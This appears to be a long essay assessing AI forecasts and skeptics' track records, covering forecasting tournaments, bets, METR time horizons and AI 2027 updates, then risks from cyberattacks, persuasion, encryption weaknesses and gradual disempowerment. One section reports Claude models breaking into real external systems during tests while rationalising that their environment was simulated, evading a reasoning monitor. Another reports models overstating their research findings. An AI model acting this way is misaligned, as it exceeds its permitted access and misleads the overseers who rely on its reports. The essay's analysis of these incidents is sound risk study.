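Suppose Ann gave an event a 2 percent chance, Bob gave it 9 percent, and a reader trusted them equally beforehand. If the event happens, the odds that Bob is the better guide become

$$\frac{0.09}{0.02} = 4.5$$

to 1, so the reader's trust in Bob should rise from 50 percent to about 82 percent. Both of them called the event unlikely, but Ann was much further off. If the event does not happen, the ratio is 0.98/0.91, or about 1.08, and trust in Ann rises only to 52 percent. It takes about twenty such non-events to make up for one surprise. Someone who gives low numbers to everything can therefore look good for years and lose most of that credit in an afternoon.

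### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast dangers to humanity. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither persuaded the other much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

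By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
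| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad row is nearly the same as the Ann and Bob case. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists, but that would be right only if the four outcomes were independent. They all depended on how fast language models improved, so together they are not much stronger evidence than a single surprising outcome. The specialists also thought these outcomes unlikely, giving them an average probability of about 25 percent.

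Forecasters had already underestimated progress in similar contests run by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021 his forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of the MATH problems by June 2022, but a Google model solved 50 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the machine-learning researchers in these contests were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

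Across all 38 questions in the tournament, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air fell even further short of the forecasts. Expecting new technology to disappoint therefore made forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

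The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views about long-run risk, so readers cannot use the tournament to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe. The surprises in AI are relevant to the first factor in the formula for priority, the chance that a dangerous capability exists by some date. Superforecasters who gave extinction a low probability because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise it, but the Olympiad result gives almost no reason to do so to those who expected capable AI to be controllable.

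The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent, so a yes would shift trust toward the specialists by a factor of nine, although it is odd for so large a shift to depend on one philosopher's judgment.

### Dates that kept moving

AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, included milestones that researchers expected much sooner than human-level AI, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) pointed out that these would show how reliable the experts were. The median researcher expected AI to match people at translation by 2024, which was about right, and at writing high-school essays by 2026, which was a few years too late. The forecasts for mathematics were much further off. The researchers expected AI to win the Putnam competition, a hard contest for American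 undergraduates, by about 2050, and to routinely prove theorems fit for the top journals by about 2060. In November 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human had scored 90.

The forecast date for human-level AI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved much closer in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the forecast date by which AI could do every human occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Most narrower milestones also moved closer, by about a year on average.

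These forecasts are not very coherent. Being better than people at every task should imply being able to do every job, yet the researchers put the two almost 70 years apart. The size of the jump also suggests that the earlier forecasts were not well thought out, because although ChatGPT was a striking product, someone who had followed the research closely had less reason to be surprised by it. The long dates of 2022 look more like a default than a considered judgement, and a capability skeptic who cited them as expert opinion was relying on weak evidence.

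### Two bets

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, tested ChatGPT on his autumn 2022 labour economics exam and gave it a D. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise. He bet the researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that by January 2029 no AI would get an A on five of Caplan's six latest exams.

GPT-4 took the same exam three months later and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-best mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B within three. He did not concede in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, because he still gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. To rule out that the model had seen the answers, he then gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before. GPT-4 got the top mark, he reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

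Caplan has effectively lost his bet, whatever happens by 2029. He took a base rate for how often technologies live up to their promises in the economy and used it to predict whether a program could answer exam questions. He might still be right about the economy. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he admits that AI has developed much faster than most people expected but still scoffs at the idea that it will kill everyone. He describes paying a man $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030.

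The other bet is still open. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, list ten tasks and bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by that date. Brundage pays $20,000 to charity if it cannot, and Marcus pays $2,000 if it can. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early group of 54 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave him a 17 percent chance.

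Several of the tasks look much easier now than in December 2024, when the two men agreed on them. One is to learn a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's games come close to that. Another is to turn published proofs into a form a computer can check. But three of the ten tasks require a book that could win a Pulitzer, a screenplay that could win an Oscar, and a discovery that could win a Nobel, all with little or no human help. Even if AI manages the other seven, Brundage needs at least one of these three to win. His best chance is the mathematics of 2026, if the judges accept a theorem as a scientific discovery and decide that the people involved contributed little enough.

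According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also made a shorter-term forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

### The mathematics of 2026

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected somebody to settle the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. After OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, the forecast moved up only to 2035. Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters on the site do not keep their predictions up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

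AI did no better than people at forecasting the proof. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Claude for the chance that an effort like this would succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Alpöge's own timeline covers 41 days, from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November. The October manuscripts were a warning that such a proof might be possible, and one of them also supplied a starting point.

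Nearly everybody made this mistake, and enthusiasts had earlier made the opposite one. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. There are seven of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and each carries a million-dollar prize. No model solved one that year. But OpenAI released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, nine months after McLau's deadline (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Someone who had given 1 percent for 2025 deserves some credit over McLau, by about 2.5 to 1, because they gave what happened a probability of 0.99 and he gave it 0.40. If both had given the same numbers for 2026, the ratio would be 60 to 1 in McLau's favor.

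After the proof, the probability on a betting market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent within about a week. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction. He may well be right, and the jump makes the forecasts from before the proof look even less carefully considered.

### METR's time horizons

Mathematical problems arrive one at a time, which makes a trend hard to see. The evaluation group METR tries to measure one by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to AI models. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

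$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds on a task that would take a person an hour; the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

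In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, more than double the previous record, though that estimate was extremely uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In response, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too low. The November figure is close to her original forecast. The two sets of tasks differ, so the match does not fully vindicate her, but it shows how easy it is to overcorrect after a surprise.

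There are good reasons not to take the exact hours literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that these errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

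A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizon estimates based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their employees' use of AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's rate real work would lag the tests by only a year and a half. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If he is right, this is one of the skeptics' better results of 2026, and it especially supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of test scores.

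### Taxis, robots and radiologists

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, has the longest public scorecard of any skeptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that the predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

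Brooks's forecasts about self-driving cars were far more accurate than those of the people selling them. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis would not serve ten major American cities before 2025, or fifty before 2028. Waymo, the leading service, operated in five such cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks marked the second prediction correct 18 months early, in the mid-2026 *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because he did not believe Waymo could grow fivefold in a single year.

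His forecasts about robots also did well. He had predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, or one that could help an old person wash, dress and get out of bed. He reports that nobody has yet shown a machine that reliably does even one of the tasks involved in such care.

Brooks grades his own predictions generously in places, however. He predicted that no driverless taxi would take passengers between points of their choosing, even within a limited area, before 2032, but Waymo's customers were doing this by 2024. Brooks replies that such cars are not truly driverless, because remote staff help them when they get confused. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports his point, since so many Waymo cars requested remote help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. But a reader of the original prediction would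 probably not have expected such a service before 2032.

He also claims to have predicted that a "next big thing" would arrive in AI between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as it. But he predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are a form of deep learning.

Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than", so they count as correct if the event never happens. This makes a good record easier to achieve, though less so than it sounds, because so many people were confidently predicting earlier dates. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's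 job, and hospitals must also deal with regulation, liability and rising demand. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly.

Forecasts about general AI have failed in the same direction, by predicting it too early. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm able to prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast mostly false and Taelin's false. Taelin's definition shows how much the choice of test matters. Models now easily prove harder theorems than most programmers could, but hardly anyone thinks this alone makes them general.

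### The AI 2027 authors change their minds

The most detailed forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman in the course of 2027. Its authors regarded 2027 as the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. They have since published regular updates:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
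|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo: 50 percent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | All the authors: probably in 2027 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Progress then outran their revised forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change in their forecasts mainly to faster progress in coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only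 slightly earlier.

The jump in November was mainly due to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

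These revisions went in both directions as evidence arrived, as a calibrated forecaster's should, though critics sometimes mock them. The survey respondents moved only one way. Still, one report moved the forecast by more than a year, which shows that nobody's predicted date is very reliable. Outsiders also cannot check that report properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The new forecast can at least be checked by the start of 2028. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before then.

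### Open-ended research

For the November forecast to come true, AI must be able to write code, choose good questions, design experiments and judge what the results mean. AI agents still did the last three badly in the tests of 2026.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. In October the research group Epoch AI reported a stricter test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 percent.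 Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are hard to interpret.

METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised.

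These failures are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's speed, because researchers who no longer have to write or debug their own code can try many more ideas, even if they still come up with the ideas themselves. The failures are harder to reconcile with the claim that a company will soon prefer AI researchers to human ones. But each test covered only a handful of problems, and Epoch had difficulty finding a method that the newest models had not encountered, which suggests that tests like these will go out of date quickly.

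### Which skeptical claims failed, which held up, and which nobody could test

Skeptics have done worst when predicting that AI would not soon do tasks that a computer or an answer key can check, such as answering exam questions, solving Olympiad problems, proving theorems and writing short programs. Dreyfus made the same mistake about chess. Developers can generate millions of such problems and reward a model for each correct answer, so a published weakness becomes a training target.

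Skeptics' claims about physical work and how quickly institutions change have held up much better, even against forecasts by people who knew the technology as well as Hinton did. In the 1960s Simon predicted that machines would soon be able to do any work a man can do, and later forecasters have made almost the same error in these areas. The record on judgement and open-ended research also favours the skeptics so far, but it goes back only as far as serious testing of these abilities.

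Many of the most confident claims were never tested. Brooks predicted that no robot before 2050 would have "any real idea about its own existence" comparable to a six-year-old's idea of people's existence, but he did not say how anyone would find out. Searle's claim that programs do not understand is compatible with any behaviour. Building general AI would disprove the claim that it is impossible, but failing to build it by any given date would not prove the claim.

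The claim that current methods will not lead to general AI is the one that matters most to researchers deciding what to work on. It should be testable, but hardly anyone who makes it has said what counts as a current method. Since 2020 developers have added human feedback, long written reasoning, code execution and proof checkers to the original word predictor. Marcus and his opponents can both cite the resulting systems as support, Marcus because of the additions and his opponents because of the results. Anyone betting on the claim would first have to agree on which additions are allowed.

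## What a calibrated skeptic should still worry about

Researchers have to choose what to work on long before anyone settles that bet. Skeptics who want to be well calibrated, so that about one in ten of the events they give 10 percent really happens, will put some probability on general AI arriving soon, perhaps 5 percent within ten years. How much that low number should affect their priorities depends on how capable an AI system must be to cause each kind of harm:

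| Ability needed | Risks |
|---|---|
| What chatbots and agents can already do | Unsafe advice, fraud, mass persuasion, agents that damage outside systems |
| Expert skill in fields where a computer can check the results | Broken encryption, large-scale cyberattacks |
| Doing most jobs as well as people, without plans of its own | Mass unemployment, gradual loss of human influence |
| Outperforming people at nearly everything while pursuing goals | AI takeover |

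AI already has the abilities in the top two rows, so for harms from those abilities the first factor in the priority formula is 1, whatever anyone believes about general AI. The table ranks abilities, not how severe the resulting harm would be. A system that could break the encryption behind online banking might do more damage than one that could do every office job adequately.

### Agents that broke into real systems

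In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the most serious incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier history, were much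 more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes for incidents of this kind, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented these four. But Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of danger. It would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the incident as having no real consequences. A fault in the model can therefore cause a safeguard outside the model to fail.

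The models stuck to their assigned tasks and worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, so none of this is evidence of an AI planning a takeover. In a simulated test based on the worst incident, newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the model involved. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a mild verdict, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

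Such incidents should particularly worry people who think AI systems do not understand their situation. An agent is dangerous when it combines expertise in breaking into computers with poor judgment about whether they are real. Other companies have had similar trouble. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

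People also deliberately use AI to cause harm. Smith (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious uses of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biology.

### Persuasion and misplaced trust

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers moved people's opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. AI was also about three times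 as effective at getting people to give real money to charity. Giving to charity is not exactly against the donor's interests, and having to type probably handicapped canvassers used to talking, so the prediction may survive in a narrow form, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that the effect on an election also depends on how many people the persuader reaches. If 2 percent of voters agreed to a conversation that moved them by 13 points, about as much as AI did in the comparison with the canvassers, the average shift across all voters would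 be 0.26 points. An everyday assistant that moved its users by only 1 point would shift the average by 0.5 points if half of all voters used it. Either shift could decide a close election, unless the other side used the same methods and cancelled it out.

Chatbots can also do harm without anyone directing them to persuade. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or encouraged them to kill themselves. Proving that a chatbot caused a particular death will be difficult, but the alleged harms require only that people trust the program, as users trusted ELIZA in the 1960s. If a billion people use chatbots, serious harm to even one in a million would affect 1,000 people.

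### Weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. AI was part of the reason this time. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

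*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials also saw no immediate threat. Outsiders cannot judge the danger because the companies are withholding their methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) offers one hint, quoting Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed. He advised assuming that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two very common cryptographic methods.

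The discoveries had a precedent in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Marcus's view that AI does best where a computer can check its answers is no reason to worry less about codebreaking, because a computer can check those answers too. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can quickly find the two prime numbers whose product is published, and anyone who finds them can confirm it by multiplying.

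Encryption also shows why a distant danger can require early work. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they are able to. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for such cases, which is that data are at risk if

$$x + y > z$$

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and z is how long until attackers can break it. A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs three years to change its systems should start now unless it is confident that attackers are more than 23 years away from breaking the encryption.

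### Many small failures

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another route, called "accumulative", in which smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society's resilience until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In line with this, the classification in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the competence needed for gradual loss of control as "variable".

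Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. False information has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has destabilised the economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already weakened financial markets, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

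Weakening each of several safeguards can make a catastrophe far more likely. Suppose a shock becomes a catastrophe only if five independent safeguards all fail, and each fails 10 percent of the time. All five then fail in one of every 100,000 shocks. If years of smaller damage raise each failure rate to 50 percent, all five fail in one of every 32. Each safeguard still works half the time, but a shock is about 3,000 times more likely to become a catastrophe.

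The argument is weak on permanence. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. Her scenario is therefore more convincing as a route to a terrible catastrophe than to an existential one. It also assumes more capable AI than the general idea requires, since AI in her 2040 has eliminated nearly 40 percent of early-2020s jobs and maintains and improves itself.

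Kasirzadeh's account still gives skeptics reason not to treat present harms and existential risk as rival subjects. She cites an interview in which Hinton said his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider existentially serious. If harms can accumulate, someone who studies fraud or surveillance may be working on an early stage of a catastrophe. She proposes that separate bodies watch each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI.

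### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence over society without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Voting and boycotts give people some deliberate control, but companies also need workers, and a state funded by income tax needs a population healthy and educated enough to pay it. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

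If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments no longer depend on people to do it. Companies that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and better means of watching them. Attempts to fix this can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on a government over which they have lost their economic influence. All of this could happen while each AI system follows its instructions perfectly, so aligning individual systems would not be enough.

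Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either. Taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight would help, but both mean giving up some of AI's benefits, and the more people give up, the more tempted they will be to evade the rules or move to a country without them.

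This route eventually requires very capable AI, but no sudden jump in ability. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that outcompete people in almost all of society's functions, which is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. A skeptic who thinks such machines are impossible can consistently dismiss most of the argument, but expecting them to take 40 years is no reason to dismiss it, because the argument describes a slow arrival.

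Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they depict societies moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed their course. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that competition would weaken it. But they do not show that competition would always overcome resistance, and strikes, bans and election results could change the outcome.

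Resistance is only partly reassuring. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports a small example from December 2026, when conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets for a week.

### A 5 percent chance of general AI

Suppose a skeptic gives general AI a 5 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and a 5 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The product is

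$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

or 0.25 percent, which is 1 in 400. Other estimates give very different results:

| Chance of arrival | 1% chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |

Societies already pay to reduce smaller risks than most of these. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.1 percent over a decade, and such an accident would kill far fewer people. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide, large enough to cause a global disaster, hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which is a 0.002 percent chance per decade. That is a fifth of the smallest number in the table, and governments have paid astronomers to find nearly all the asteroids of that size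 that come near the Earth.

The comparison does not settle how much to spend, because that also depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk. Astronomers know how to find asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody has an equally well-tested way to control general AI. A skeptic can accept the 0.25 percent figure and still conclude, as Littman did in 2015, that little of today's work will reduce it.

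Multiplying two best guesses can also hide uncertainty. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but warns that averages mislead when the inputs might be wrong by orders of magnitude. For example, the skeptic's 5 percent chance of catastrophe might average two equally likely possibilities, 0.1 percent and 9.9 percent. The overall risk is then either 0.005 percent or about 0.5 percent. The average is still the right figure for deciding how much to spend on protection, but the two possibilities differ so much that finding out which is true would be valuable.

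The product can also be too low if both probabilities rise together, as they might if fast progress left less time for safety work. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, with both probabilities at 9 percent, or slow, with both at 1 percent. Each probability averages 5 percent, and multiplying those averages gives a risk of 0.25 percent. The actual risk is the average of 0.81 percent and 0.01 percent, which is 0.41 percent.

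### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that governments should not rely on estimates like these at all. They reason, as in their later paper, that there are no similar past events and no reliable theory to base a number on, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most worried quarter of AI specialists gave extinction by 2100 at least a 12 percent chance, while the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave it almost none.

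A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk a hundredfold without anyone noticing.

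The essay is right that nobody should treat 0.25 percent as a measurement. But it also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader pointed out that the same uncertainty applies to that claim. If nobody can estimate the risk, we can't say with confidence that restrictions raise it.

Their objection matters most for precautions that could do serious harm themselves. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cut the risk of human extinction by a fifth but delay medicines that would have saved a million lives. If the risk is 0.25 percent, and 8 billion people are alive, the pause saves 4 million lives on average (0.0025 × 0.2 × 8 billion). If the risk is 0.01 percent, it saves 160,000, fewer than the delay loses. The available evidence isn't good enough to show which estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government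 must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a guess is not a justification.

The case for cheap measures depends much less on which estimate is right. Isolating test systems properly, reporting incidents and replacing weak encryption are worthwhile either way, because they also prevent harms that are already happening or imminent. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that help even if the existential risk is negligible.

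Precautions can also backfire. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their codebreaking research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have an interest in this argument, but it is a good one as long as they can keep the findings secret.

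### Where opponents agree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not, and asked them to work out why they disagreed (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, typically worked on the project for 80 hours over eight weeks, and the concerned group, all specialists, for 31. During the project, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

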